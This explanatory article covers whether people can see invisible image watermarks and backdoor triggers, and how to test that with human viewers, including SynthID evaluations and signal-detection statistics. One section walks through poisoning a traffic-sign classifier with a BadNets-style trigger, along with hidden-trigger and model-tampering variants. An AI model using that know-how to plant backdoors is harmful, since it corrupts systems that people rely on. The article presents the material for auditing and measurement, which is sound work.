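# Human perceptibility of watermarks and backdoor triggers in images

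## What is added to images, and who is meant not to notice

A digital watermark is a pattern added to an image so that a person or a program can later detect it or read a message from it. Companies that run image generators mark their output to show where it came from. A studio that fears leaks may put a different mark, called a fingerprint, on each copy. Attackers also add patterns to images, to make image-recognition software give wrong answers. The designers of all these patterns often call them invisible, but often nobody has tested whether people can see them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, rebuilt twenty published attacks on image-recognition models and reported that very few such attacks had ever been tested with human judges.

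### Images as numbers

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels therefore holds 786,432 numbers. Adding a pattern changes some of them. The residual is the marked image minus the original, calculated number by number. If a pixel's red value goes from 120 to 123, the residual there is +3, and wherever nothing changed it is 0.

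The residual contains the whole alteration, but whether anyone will see it also depends on the image. A change of +3 in pixel value may be visible in a flat grey sky but not in gravel.

Some watermarks have no residual in this sense, because there is no unmarked original to subtract. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that add the mark during generation, for instance by altering the random noise from which an image generator starts.

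### Four kinds of addition

The simplest addition is a visible logo or name, which viewers are meant to notice. OpenAI has put visible watermarks on clips from Sora, its video generator, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Software has become good at erasing such marks, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for the renewed interest in hidden watermarks.

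An invisible watermark often carries a payload, which is a message measured in bits. Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which built the SynthID watermark, offer outside partners a version that fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, enough to give each of more than 10^40 pictures a different number. A payload might identify the model that made the image, the user who requested it or the time it was made. Some watermarks have no payload, so a detector can only report that the mark is there.

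A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model, and a trigger is a pattern that makes the rule apply when shown to the model. The standard example is BadNets, an attack whose published tests included traffic signs. In Liu and colleagues' reconstruction, the trigger is a black-and-white, 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of the image. It covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign photograph.

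Finally, an attacker can make a model with no backdoor misread an image by adding a perturbation, which is a set of small changes to pixel values, usually spread over the whole image. The attacker limits the size of these changes. By default, Liu and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 of the 255 levels. The simplest method calculates whether raising or lowering each value would worsen the model's answer, then shifts every value in that direction at once. A person still sees the same stop sign, perhaps with some grain.

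These terms overlap because "watermark" and "trigger" describe the purpose of a change to an image, while "perturbation" and "patch" (a strong change confined to a small region) describe its form. Both watermarks and triggers can be patches or perturbations.

### How a poisoned training set teaches a backdoor

Take a model that has to name traffic signs.

1. Training starts from labelled photographs. The training program runs them through the model, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors.
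2. An attacker slips some poisoned images into the collection. These are training images altered to teach the backdoor: here, stop signs with the small square in the corner and the label "go straight".
3. Everything about the sign in a poisoned image points to "stop", except the label. What sets these images apart from ordinary stop signs is the square. The model can fit all the labels only by learning two rules: go by the sign, unless the square is present, in which case answer "go straight".
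4. In use, the model names ordinary signs correctly, so a test on clean photographs reveals nothing. A stop sign with the square on it comes out as "go straight".

What an auditor should look for depends on the backdoor. In one attack that Liu and colleagues tested, called Hidden Trigger, the poisoned images keep their correct labels and the trigger stays out of sight until the model is in use, so an auditor who searched the training set for the trigger would be looking for the wrong pattern. Other attackers leave the training data alone and tamper with the finished model, for instance by attaching a small extra network that responds to the trigger. The only altered images anyone could catch are then those that arrive when the attacker uses the backdoor.

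### How an embedder and a reader handle a watermark

SynthID and many other recent watermarks use two neural networks. The embedder (or encoder) takes a picture and a payload and returns a picture of the same size. The reader (or decoder) estimates each bit of the payload from a picture, without the original.

Engineers train the two together. In each round the embedder marks a picture with a random payload. The training program then damages the marked picture as ordinary use might, by compressing, cropping, rotating or recolouring it, and passes the result to the reader. It compares the reader's guesses with the true bits and adjusts both networks to reduce the errors. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as follows, in slightly simplified form:

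minimise the average of ℓ( g(τ(f(x, c))), c ), subject to d(x, f(x, c)) ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, c the payload, f the embedder, τ the damage, g the reader and ℓ the penalty for wrong bits. The condition on the right is meant to keep the mark invisible. It limits d, a measure of how different the marked picture looks from the original, to ε, the most that the engineers will allow. Without that condition the task would be trivial, since a bold enough pattern can survive almost any damage and carry a long message. But d is a formula used in place of a human viewer, and Gowal and colleagues say that no automated metric they know of can replace human evaluation.

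Recovering a whole payload is much harder than recovering most of it. If the reader gets each bit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will read all 136 bits correctly only about one time in four. Designers therefore often use some of the bits for redundancy, so that a program can correct a few errors. SynthID also separates detecting a mark from reading its payload. Google's engineers set the detection threshold afterwards, so that the reader rarely reports a mark in an unmarked picture.

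(Sources disagree about where SynthID belongs. Cao and colleagues class it with the methods that mark a picture during generation. Google's own engineers describe the image version as a layer applied to the finished picture, and they are in a position to know.)

### Three shapes

Additions to images, whatever their purpose, tend to take one of three forms: faint noise everywhere, a strong local patch, or a change to the whole image, such as a colour filter or a slight warp. Liu and colleagues sort attacks this way, and their measurements show how differently the three forms distribute their changes across an image. They made 1,000 altered images per attack for each of six datasets. The last column below is the square root of their mean squared change, which gives a typical change per colour value over the whole picture.

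| Addition | Shape | Share of pixels altered | Typical change, in levels out of 255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple adversarial perturbation | Faint noise everywhere | 99% | 8 |
| BadNets square | Local patch | 1.5% | 18 |
| Instagram's "Nashville" filter | Whole-image change | 99% | 65 |
| Slight elastic warp | Whole-image change | 73% | 7 |

The figure of 18 for the square is an average over the whole picture, almost all of which is unchanged. Inside the square, the change is roughly 150 levels. The warp's numbers resemble those of the noise, but the warp adds no grain. It only shifts parts of the picture slightly, so to detect it a viewer would have to notice that a straight edge had become a little less straight.

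A logo is usually a patch, and most invisible watermarks from an embedder network are faint noise. The categories can overlap. One attack blends a cartoon cat faintly over the entire photograph, and another scatters a fixed pattern across about a quarter of the pixels. Liu and colleagues count both as whole-image changes, though the scattered pattern could equally be classed as noise.

### Four things "invisible" can mean

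The strictest requirement for hiding a mark from people is that nobody can see it when comparing the marked image with the original. The viewer can zoom in and only has to find a difference.

A weaker standard is that nobody notices the mark when they see the marked image without the original. Most viewers are in this position and can judge the image only by their sense of what pictures look like. Google's engineers used both standards for SynthID, comparing images side by side themselves and showing single images to outside raters.

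People see some additions but do not suspect them. The Nashville filter is the clearest case. When Liu and colleagues showed the filtered image next to the original, participants reported a difference 98.6% of the time. When participants saw the filtered image without its original, they called it suspicious only 33% to 39% of the time, and in the same tests they called 12% to 24% of unaltered images suspicious. A colour shift of 65 levels is hard to miss, so participants probably saw it and took it for the photographer's taste. Liu and colleagues call the attacker's goal "visual benignness", but the term covers both this case and the previous one. A participant who answers "benign" may have seen nothing, or may have seen the pattern and not suspected it, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

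The last meaning is that no program finds the mark, whether or not people can see it. This is the aim of steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody can tell there is one. Most watermarks on AI-generated images don't aim for this. Their owners announce them publicly and build the program that finds them. A program can also miss a mark that a person would spot at once, but people and programs can usually both find patch triggers. Liu and colleagues found them the easiest kind of trigger for people to notice, and note that defensive software that reconstructs triggers can usually detect them too.

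So a claim that a mark is invisible is incomplete until it names the inspector and what the inspector has in hand.

### Who inspects

When someone sells or generates a picture with a watermark, the person meant not to notice the mark is the buyer or user. This person has one image, with no original to compare it to, and isn't looking for anything hidden. The seller worries that the mark will look like a flaw. Secrecy hardly matters, because a buyer who knows about the watermark but can't see it has no reason to complain.

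Someone who plans to leak a confidential picture has more reason to look for a mark, because it would identify their copy. They may also compare their copy with a colleague's, which is close to a side-by-side test, although neither copy is the unmarked original.

A dataset auditor checks training images for poisoning. Liu and colleagues distinguish three types of auditor by the clean images they have for comparison. An informed auditor, typically the owner of the data, has the originals and can compare each training image with its original. A knowledgeable auditor has other clean images from the same collection but not the originals. A referenceless auditor, such as a novice who downloads a ready-made model from the internet, has nothing to compare with. Against the last two, a trigger that looks like a scratch or a filter may work as well as an invisible one.

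In model theft the roles are reversed, and the victim hides the pattern from the thief. An owner may mark a dataset, or plant a backdoor in a model, to prove later that someone else's model derives from it. The thief wants to find and remove the mark, and can probably search for it with software as well as by eye.

### How common invisible marks are

Until recently, few people outside the trade would have encountered an invisible watermark. Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content with SynthID by May 2025 and over 100 billion images and videos a year later, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the total had passed 180 billion images and videos by October 2026. The last two figures imply that Google was marking about 4 billion images and videos a week.

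OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark in May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface. It also attaches signed metadata that records where the image came from. A screenshot or an upload can strip the metadata from the file, but the watermark is in the pixels. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). China legally requires watermarks on AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act has transparency rules that include machine-readable marks.

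Since 7 October 2026, anyone has been able to check a file with Google's detector, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao among the partners whose content the detector recognises, with Apple to follow. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and its Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day, or about one check for every several hundred new marks.

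## Testing whether people can see a mark

A tester has to decide, roughly in this order, who the viewers are and what they can compare the picture with, how they see the picture, what question they answer, which pictures they see, which unmarked controls to include, and how to analyse the answers. Each choice can make a mark seem more or less visible in the results, so a designer who wants to call a mark "invisible" in a paper's abstract can often do so without falsifying anything.

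### The viewer

Liu and colleagues ran a separate test for each of their three types of auditor. In the side-by-side test, participants viewed 20 pairs of pictures and reported whether the two in each pair looked identical. In the other two tests, participants judged 20 single pictures as benign or suspicious, either after seeing three clean pictures from the same collection or without seeing any clean examples. A tester who wants to know whether a buyer will complain needs a test like the one without examples. An auditor who has kept the originals needs the side-by-side test.

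Observers' experience also affects the results. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has published advice on testing pictures with human viewers since 1974. The current edition of its recommendation BT.500, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), excludes observers who know the system under test in detail because they worked on it. These people know where to look, so they don't represent the public well, but they are useful for a deliberately hard test. Gowal and colleagues used their own team for this purpose. If insiders can't find a mark, outsiders probably can't either, but a mark that insiders find may still be invisible to outsiders.

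ITU also wants at least 15 observers, screened for normal eyesight and colour vision, and asks testers with fewer to call their study "informal".

### Change blindness

Whether someone who has the original can spot the difference depends a great deal on how the two pictures are shown. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed people a photograph that kept alternating with an altered version of itself. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank of 80 milliseconds, and each version appeared twice before the switch. The changes were large, with an object vanishing, going from blue to red, or moving by a few degrees of visual angle. Ten observers in each experiment viewed 48 scenes, knowing that every one contained a change.

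Observers were slow to find the changes. Five other people had described the scenes beforehand. Changes to things that at least three of them had mentioned took an average of 4.7 seconds to find, or 7.3 alternations. Changes to things that none of them had mentioned took 10.9 seconds, or 17.1 alternations, although these changes covered more of the picture. In a few scenes, observers needed 50 seconds or more. When the experimenters removed the blanks, the average fell to 0.9 seconds.

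Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. Showing each version for longer without interruption barely helped, so observers already had enough time to take in the picture. Telling them beforehand, in a word or two, which part would change made them much faster at finding it, so the change had been visible all along. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only when they are attending to the thing that changes. A sudden change normally produces a small burst of motion that draws attention to it, but the blanks produce motion everywhere, which hides the small burst.

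Eye movements have much the same effect as the blanks. When a viewer compares two pictures side by side, the view smears as the eyes move from one to the other, and the viewer has to remember the first picture. If the pictures alternate in the same place with no blank, the difference flickers and draws attention immediately. In a single-image test, the viewer has neither the flicker nor a second picture to compare. A flicker test is therefore stricter than a side-by-side test, and both are much stricter than a single-image test.

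The comparison with single images is partly inference, since Rensink and colleagues changed whole objects and always showed both versions. Some marks are also too faint to see even when a viewer looks straight at them, and attention does not help viewers detect these marks.

### Screen, distance, zoom and time

BT.500 is about television, but its viewing conditions also suit still pictures. The ITU defines the standard viewing distance as the one at which neighbouring pixels are one arc-minute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart at the eye. That distance is 3.2 times the picture's height for a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and 1.6 times for a 4K picture.

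On a 27-inch, 1,080-line monitor, the standard viewing distance is a little over a metre, which is further than most people sit from a desktop screen. A mark that viewers can't see at that distance may therefore be visible in an office. Zooming in has the same effect as moving closer, so forbidding it makes a test more likely to find a mark invisible. Testers who allow zooming should report it.

For laboratory tests, ITU recommends a dim room and a peak screen brightness of 70 to 250 candelas per square metre. For home conditions, it allows 200 lux of room light on the screen and a brighter picture. It also asks testers to switch off image enhancement in consumer screens and report the make and model.

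Resizing test images needs care because it can change how visible a mark is. Liu and colleagues shrank their larger photographs to 200 by 200 pixels and enlarged the tiny ones fourfold. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which tends to weaken fine noise, while enlarging makes a small square easier to spot.

Viewers are more likely to detect a mark the longer they look, until they tire. Liu and colleagues' participants took a median of 91 seconds over 20 pairs, less than five seconds a pair. Somebody about to leak a confidential picture would surely look for longer. The ITU limits a session to half an hour. It also recommends a random order and starting with about five practice presentations, whose answers are discarded.

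### The question

Four questions are common, and they measure different things.

| Question | What the viewer has | What pure guessing gives | What the question favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which one is marked? | The original and the marked picture, in random order | 50% correct | Detection: even a faint hunch raises the score |
| Are these identical? | The original and a second picture, sometimes an exact copy | As many "different" answers for copies as for marked pictures | Detection, if viewers are willing to say "different" |
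| Do you see an artefact? | One picture | As many reports for unmarked pictures as for marked ones | Invisibility: the picture's other flaws compete with the mark |
| Is this suspicious? | One picture, perhaps with clean examples | As many reports for unmarked pictures as for marked ones | Invisibility: a change that looks natural gets through |

Watermark designers have often used a rating scale instead. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2018), in *Robust curvelet domain watermarking technique that preserves cleanness of high quality images*, had ten image and watermark experts score pictures shown on a 49-inch television. Their best method averaged 4.9. They called this near-perfect and took it to mean that viewers could hardly tell the marked pictures from the originals.

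But the same average on a five-point scale would result if nine experts saw nothing and the tenth took a point off every marked picture. Kim and colleagues may well be right about their mark, which changed no pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255 in the example they show, but the ratings are weak evidence for their claim. Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, consider scales running from "excellent" to "bad" adequate for obvious damage but not for subtle differences.

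### Pictures, training and controls

Since the same mark can be visible in one picture and not in another, a tester can get almost any result by choosing the pictures. ITU calls difficult material essential because a tester can allow for the difficulty when interpreting results, but cannot predict results on hard pictures from results on easy ones. The hard pictures should be ones that could occur in normal use. Where results depend on content, ITU asks for at least four items, half of them definitely difficult and half moderately so. Four is very few for a watermark that has to work on whatever images customers ask a generator to make. It makes more sense to test many kinds of picture and report the hard kinds separately, since an average over mostly easy pictures can hide the fact that the mark is visible in every logo.

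Using untrained viewers also biases a test towards finding the mark invisible. Somebody who has never seen a watermark's faint grid may mistake it for paper texture. The ITU recommends showing viewers examples of the flaws they will judge, on pictures that don't appear in the test. This training works rather like the verbal cue in the change-blindness experiments. But according to *Mistaking imagination for reality*, people who are imagining a pattern are more likely to report seeing it. Trained viewers may therefore report more marks that aren't there, which only unmarked control images can reveal.

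The unmarked control pictures must match the marked ones in everything except the mark. If the marked pictures were compressed an extra time, viewers may be detecting the compression instead. The controls must also come from the same collection, because some pictures look wrong even without a mark. In one of Liu and colleagues' collections, which shows digits against patches of photographs, participants who had no clean examples called 48.8% of the unaltered pictures suspicious. The figure stayed below 5.5% for ordinary photographs.

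A test should also include many controls, such as pairs of identical images. In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side test, only a tenth of the pairs were identical, or about two in each questionnaire. Participants who notice that nearly every pair differs may start answering "different" by habit.

### Forced choice and the just-noticeable difference

In a two-way forced choice test, the viewer must pick the marked picture from a pair and can't answer "I can't tell." A cautious viewer and a bold one who see equally well should therefore get the same score, whereas in most other designs their scores can differ.

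The score overstates how often people see the mark, because some guesses are right. If viewers see the mark in a share *s* of the trials and guess in the rest, they will be right in *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of the trials. A score of 75% then means that they saw the mark in half the trials, and a score of 55% means that they saw it in one trial in ten.

By convention, 75% correct corresponds to one just-noticeable difference, or JND. A mark at one JND is therefore far from invisible. (Some authors use JND for a difference that 75% of observers notice. That is a bigger difference: if the remaining quarter guess, 87.5% of the choices will be right.)

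A second measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), makes it possible to compare forced choices with other kinds of test. Imagine that every picture gives the viewer some impression of how altered it looks, and that this impression varies at random from one look to the next, following a bell curve. Then d′ is the distance between the average impression from marked pictures and the average from unmarked ones, in standard deviations. In a forced choice the viewer compares two impressions, each with its own random variation, so their difference varies √2 times as much as either one alone. This gives

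share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its middle. Φ reaches 75% at 0.6745, so one JND corresponds to a d′ of √2 × 0.6745, or about 0.95.

A JND also depends on how people view the images. Testolina and colleagues, who were developing a test for the JPEG standards committee, compressed five photographs with each of five methods, at ten levels of damage. In the plain version, viewers pressed a button to switch between each compressed picture and the original in the same place, at most twice a second. In the boosted version, the software enlarged the pictures, doubled every pixel difference and alternated each compressed picture with the original ten times a second.

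Viewers of the plain version could distinguish a compressed picture from the original 75% of the time at the fourth level of damage. With boosting, they reached 75% at about the second level, and differences in general looked about twice as large. Anyone who describes a mark as "below one JND" (just-noticeable difference) should therefore also report the viewing conditions.

### Yes/no answers and false alarms

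When viewers see one picture at a time and say whether it has been altered, how readily they say yes affects the result. A viewer who calls every picture altered has a detection rate of 100%, even if they can't see any of the marks. The detection rate is therefore meaningless without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered pictures that the same viewers called altered.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that separates what people can tell apart from how they prefer to answer, combines the two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the methods for doing this. For yes/no answers the formula is

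d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the reverse of Φ: it turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Here is an invented example. Two companies each test a watermark on 200 marked and 200 unmarked pictures.

| | Mark A | Mark B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked pictures called altered | 140 (70%) | 80 (40%) |
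| Unmarked pictures called altered | 100 (50%) | 20 (10%) |
| d′ | 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 |
| Expected score in a forced choice | 64% | 77% |

Mark B is the more visible of the two, at slightly above one JND, but its detection rate is much lower because its viewers were less willing to say "altered". The criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] measures this reluctance, with higher values meaning more reluctance. It is −0.26 for mark A and 0.77 for mark B.

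Real data show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues' participants flagged more of the altered pictures when they had no clean examples (67.9%, against 62.2% with examples), but they also flagged nearly twice as many unaltered ones (23.7% against 12.5%). Calculated from these pooled rates, d′ is about 1.2 without examples and about 1.5 with them.

The formula doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality* uses a common correction, which is to add half an answer to the affected count.

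### How many trials

Small effects need many trials. Suppose that a watermark is just visible enough for viewers to pick it 55% of the time in a forced choice, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing this, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alert if the mark really is invisible. The number of trials needed is

n = [ (1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 616

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the gap between 55% and 50%. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

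| True share correct | How often viewers see the mark, if they otherwise guess | d′ | Trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1 time in 2 | 0.95 | 23 |
| 60% | 1 in 5 | 0.36 | 153 |
| 55% | 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 616 |
| 51% | 1 in 50 | 0.04 | about 15,450 |

A test for 55% takes 616 trials. Split among fifteen viewers, that is 41 or 42 trials each, or about seven minutes at ten seconds a trial. Nobody is likely to run a test for 51% on every new version of a watermark, although a company that marks billions of pictures might well care about a mark that people see in one viewing in fifty.

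### "No significant difference"

Testers often compare marked with unmarked pictures, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the mark is invisible. Gowal and colleagues applied this rule to their outside raters' reports of artefacts. But a small test can fail to find a significant difference even when people can see the mark.

A forced-choice test with few trials can miss a visible mark. In a two-alternative test with 40 trials, viewers must get at least 26 right for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Viewers who see the mark in a fifth of trials and guess on the rest will be right 60% of the time on average, but they will reach 26 only about one time in three. If a non-significant result is taken to mean that the mark is invisible, this mark will pass about two times in three, and a designer could improve its chances by running fewer trials.

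Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend an equivalence test for questions of this kind. The tester first sets limits within which a difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference outside them. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a difference above the upper limit and one against a difference below the lower limit. In practice, the tester can check whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the limits.

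Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters report artefacts in 20% of unmarked and 22% of marked pictures, and that the company decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 5 percentage points. With 500 pictures of each kind, the 90% interval for the increase runs from −2 to +6 points. The difference is not significant, so the mark counts as invisible under the old rule, but the equivalence test is inconclusive because the interval extends past the 5-point limit.

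With 5,000 pictures of each kind and the same two percentages, the interval shrinks to between 0.7 and 3.3 points. The difference is now significant, so the mark would fail under the old rule. It passes the equivalence test because the company had already decided that a real effect of this size was acceptable.

When only one direction matters, as when a seller worries about extra artefacts and would not mind fewer, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, allows a single test against the upper limit. For a forced choice with the limit at 55%, a truly invisible mark then has an 80% chance of passing in about 614 trials, almost the same number as before. (Testers should still look at scores well below 50%. Viewers who keep choosing the wrong picture can tell the two apart, and perhaps they take the mark for sharpness.)

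The limits are a matter of judgement. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for choosing them could use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. That would be a poor rule for watermarks, because the company that ran the smallest test would get the widest limits. Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state their limits prominently and justify them. Readers probably couldn't judge a claim of invisibility without this information.

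### Many answers about few pictures

All these calculations assume independent trials, but ratings of the same picture are not independent. If a watermark is visible in the sky of one picture, most viewers will see it there, and asking a hundred more people about that picture reveals almost nothing about whether viewers can see the watermark in other pictures.

A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of ratings per picture and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same picture. If ρ is 0.1 and 15 people each judge the same 41 pictures, their 615 answers count as about 256 independent ones. With the same ρ, if 100 people each judge the same 6 pictures, their 600 answers count as about 55. Adding pictures is therefore usually better than adding viewers.

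Answers from the same viewer are related as well, because some people have sharper eyes or are quicker to say yes.

The ITU similarly says that when a rating test uses only a few pictures, the spread in the scores comes more from the pictures than from the people. Testolina and colleagues collected about 440,000 answers, all about five photographs. They calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling the answers to each question, which shows how far the results might shift with different answers but not with different photographs.

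A tester can instead resample whole pictures and whole viewers, or fit a multilevel model, which estimates the effect of the mark along with the variation between people and between pictures. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models over the traditional calculation and provides free software for them.

### Inattentive crowds

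The cheapest source of viewers is a crowd-work site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Liu and colleagues originally planned to run their whole study there. They started with 200 side-by-side questionnaires at $0.50 each, open only to workers with an approval rating above 95%. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones.

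The workers' answers were almost completely random: they said "different" for about half of the identical pairs and about half of the totally different ones. Liu and colleagues stopped using the site, citing the cost and the quality of the data, and recruited computer science students at three institutions. The students called identical pairs different only 5.2% of the time.

Equal rates for both kinds of pair give a d′ of zero, which is also what a perfectly invisible mark would produce. Without the control pairs, a watermark designer could have taken those 200 questionnaires as proof of success. Careless answers make a mark seem less visible on every measure, so a designer who wants it to be invisible has little incentive to look for them.

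Crowdsourced answers can still be useful if the tester screens them. Testolina and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk, and kept a batch of answers only if the worker was correct in at least 70% of comparisons between an original and its most damaged version. These two images were about 2.5 JNDs apart, so an attentive viewer should have been correct about 95% of the time even without boosting. Nearly half the batches failed, leaving 615 of 1,166 in the boosted test and 260 of 494 in the plain one. When shown pairs of identical pictures, the unfiltered workers also leaned noticeably towards answering "right". Removing the failed batches eliminated this bias.

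Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, used the same kind of test with 459 workers and 96,200 answers. Their screening removed 51 of 98 plain batches but only 46 of 600 boosted ones. Perhaps the flickering pictures held people's attention better. But the screening scored workers on ordinary comparisons as well as obvious ones. Subtle comparisons had less weight, but a careful worker who couldn't see a subtle difference still lost points. Such screening can leave mainly sharp-eyed viewers and make a mark seem more visible than it is to most people. It is safer to reject workers only for failing controls that any attentive person would get right.

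## How often people notice invisible watermarks

People seem to notice the best current watermarks only rarely when they see one picture at a time, but they can spot most published watermarks when they know what to look for and can compare the marked copy with the original side by side. The fullest evidence for both claims comes from tests of SynthID that Gowal and colleagues published in October 2025.

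### Google's engineers as viewers

SynthID's engineers tested most candidate versions on themselves during development. A viewer saw the original and the marked image side by side in random order, could zoom, and had to pick the marked one. The team usually aimed for a score within 10 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

The viewers were good at spotting the watermarks because they had learned what particular versions looked like. They also picked many of the test pictures because earlier watermarks had been hard to hide in them, or because colleagues who build Google's image generators had given feedback on them.

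The target was more lenient. Viewers who see a mark in one trial in five average 60% correct, the edge of the range, so a version that visible would meet the target about half the time. The engineers also describe their set of pictures as small, so a somewhat more visible version could meet the target by chance.

As the marks became fainter, the team let viewers abstain. This probably weakened the test, since it was no longer a forced choice.

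Gowal and colleagues add in a footnote that when trained raters compare pictures side by side, every method tested except SynthID does poorly. So trained people with the original could pick out the marks of seven published methods designed to be invisible. The comparison somewhat favors SynthID, because its engineers had been using this kind of test to choose between versions of it, and presumably nobody had done the same for the other methods.

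### Google's outside raters

In the external test, each rater saw either the original or the watermarked picture and looked for artefacts (visible flaws). Raters first studied examples of common flaws caused by watermarks or image generators, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users.

The engineers tested the seven published methods and SynthID-O, the version they offer to partners. They used 1,000 images of 1,536 by 1,536 pixels, which Google's Imagen 2 generator made from 250 prompts in 25 categories, such as historic photographs, cartoons and flat art. For each method, they collected 10,000 ratings, half on marked images and half on unmarked ones, or about five of each kind per image.

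The engineers used ten dummy images with obvious flaws as an attention check and excluded raters who recognised fewer than 70% of them. This catches people who keep answering "no artefact", but someone who reports an artefact in every picture would pass unless raters also had to point to the flaw. Such raters add equally to both rates, which shrinks any real difference between the rates.

SynthID-O increased reports of artefacts the least, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM. StegaStamp, a 2020 method for hiding links in printed photographs, increased them the most. Gowal and colleagues show the size of the differences only in charts.

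Picture size may explain part of SynthID-O's lead. Six of the seven rival methods compute their marks at 256 by 256 pixels, so the engineers had to stretch those marks sixfold to cover the test pictures. SynthID-O works at 512 by 512. Stretching can make a mark easier to see, and the ranking might be closer on small pictures. (Customers do want large ones, so the test was realistic.)

### What a five-point rise means

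If raters report artefacts in 20% of unmarked images and 25% of marked ones, Gowal and colleagues take the rise of 5 percentage points to mean that the watermark creates newly visible artefacts in at least 5% of images. The true share can be higher for two reasons.

First, raters miss some visible marks. If a mark is visible in 25% of the pictures but only one rater in five notices it there, reports rise by only 5 percentage points.

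Second, some pictures already have flaws. A portrait with six fingers on one hand will draw a report with or without a watermark, so a visible mark on it adds nothing to the count. If *u* is the share of unmarked pictures that draw a report, and raters notice the mark in a share *v* of marked pictures regardless of other flaws, then

rise = [*u* + (1 − *u*)*v*] − *u* = (1 − *u*)*v*

With *u* at 20%, a rise of 5 points means that raters noticed the mark in 6.25% of viewings.

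This reasoning applies to the true rise, whereas a test only gives an estimate. If about 20% of pictures draw a report, the 95% margin of error with 5,000 ratings a side is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 5,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That formula treats all the ratings as independent. If ratings of the same picture have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to about 1.9 points. Imagen made four pictures from each prompt, and if all 20 ratings for a prompt had that correlation, the margin would be 2.7 points. The real margin is probably smaller than this, because raters judged the same pictures with and without the mark, and a picture that looks odd without it will usually look odd with it too.

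Even with the smallest of these margins, if a watermark led people to report artefacts in an extra 1% of viewings, the difference would not be significant about three times in four. Google's rule would then count the watermark as invisible. Google now marks roughly 4 billion images and videos each week, and 1% of that is 40 million.

The average can also hide a problem with one kind of picture. Each of the 25 categories got about 200 ratings a side, which gives a margin of about 8 points. If a watermark raised artefact reports by 20 points in flat art and had no effect elsewhere, the overall rise would be 0.8 points, which the test would probably not detect.

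An equivalence test would have suited the claim better, and watermark designers have begun to use such tests. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a text watermark, applies one to human preferences between marked and unmarked answers to 6,000 questions.

### Pictures on which marks show

Flat or smooth areas give little cover, and most of the difficult pictures contain a lot of them. The examples that Gowal and colleagues list include:

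- black-and-white pictures, and others with few colours or low contrast
- logos in a few uniform colours
- slow gradients
- abstract paintings, pixel art and sparse drawings.

These are rare in the standard photograph collections that researchers use to test watermarks, but people ask image generators for them all the time.

The visible traces of a watermark depend on the method. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes waves from one method, TrustMark, and blobs from another, Video Seal. The researchers work at Meta, which also made Video Seal. The paper also explains why enlarging a mark can make it more visible. Many programs shrink a large picture, compute the mark at the smaller size and then stretch the mark to fit the original. Stretching can spread a mark that was hidden along an edge into the plain area next to it, and can make patterns that were too fine to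 notice easy to spot.

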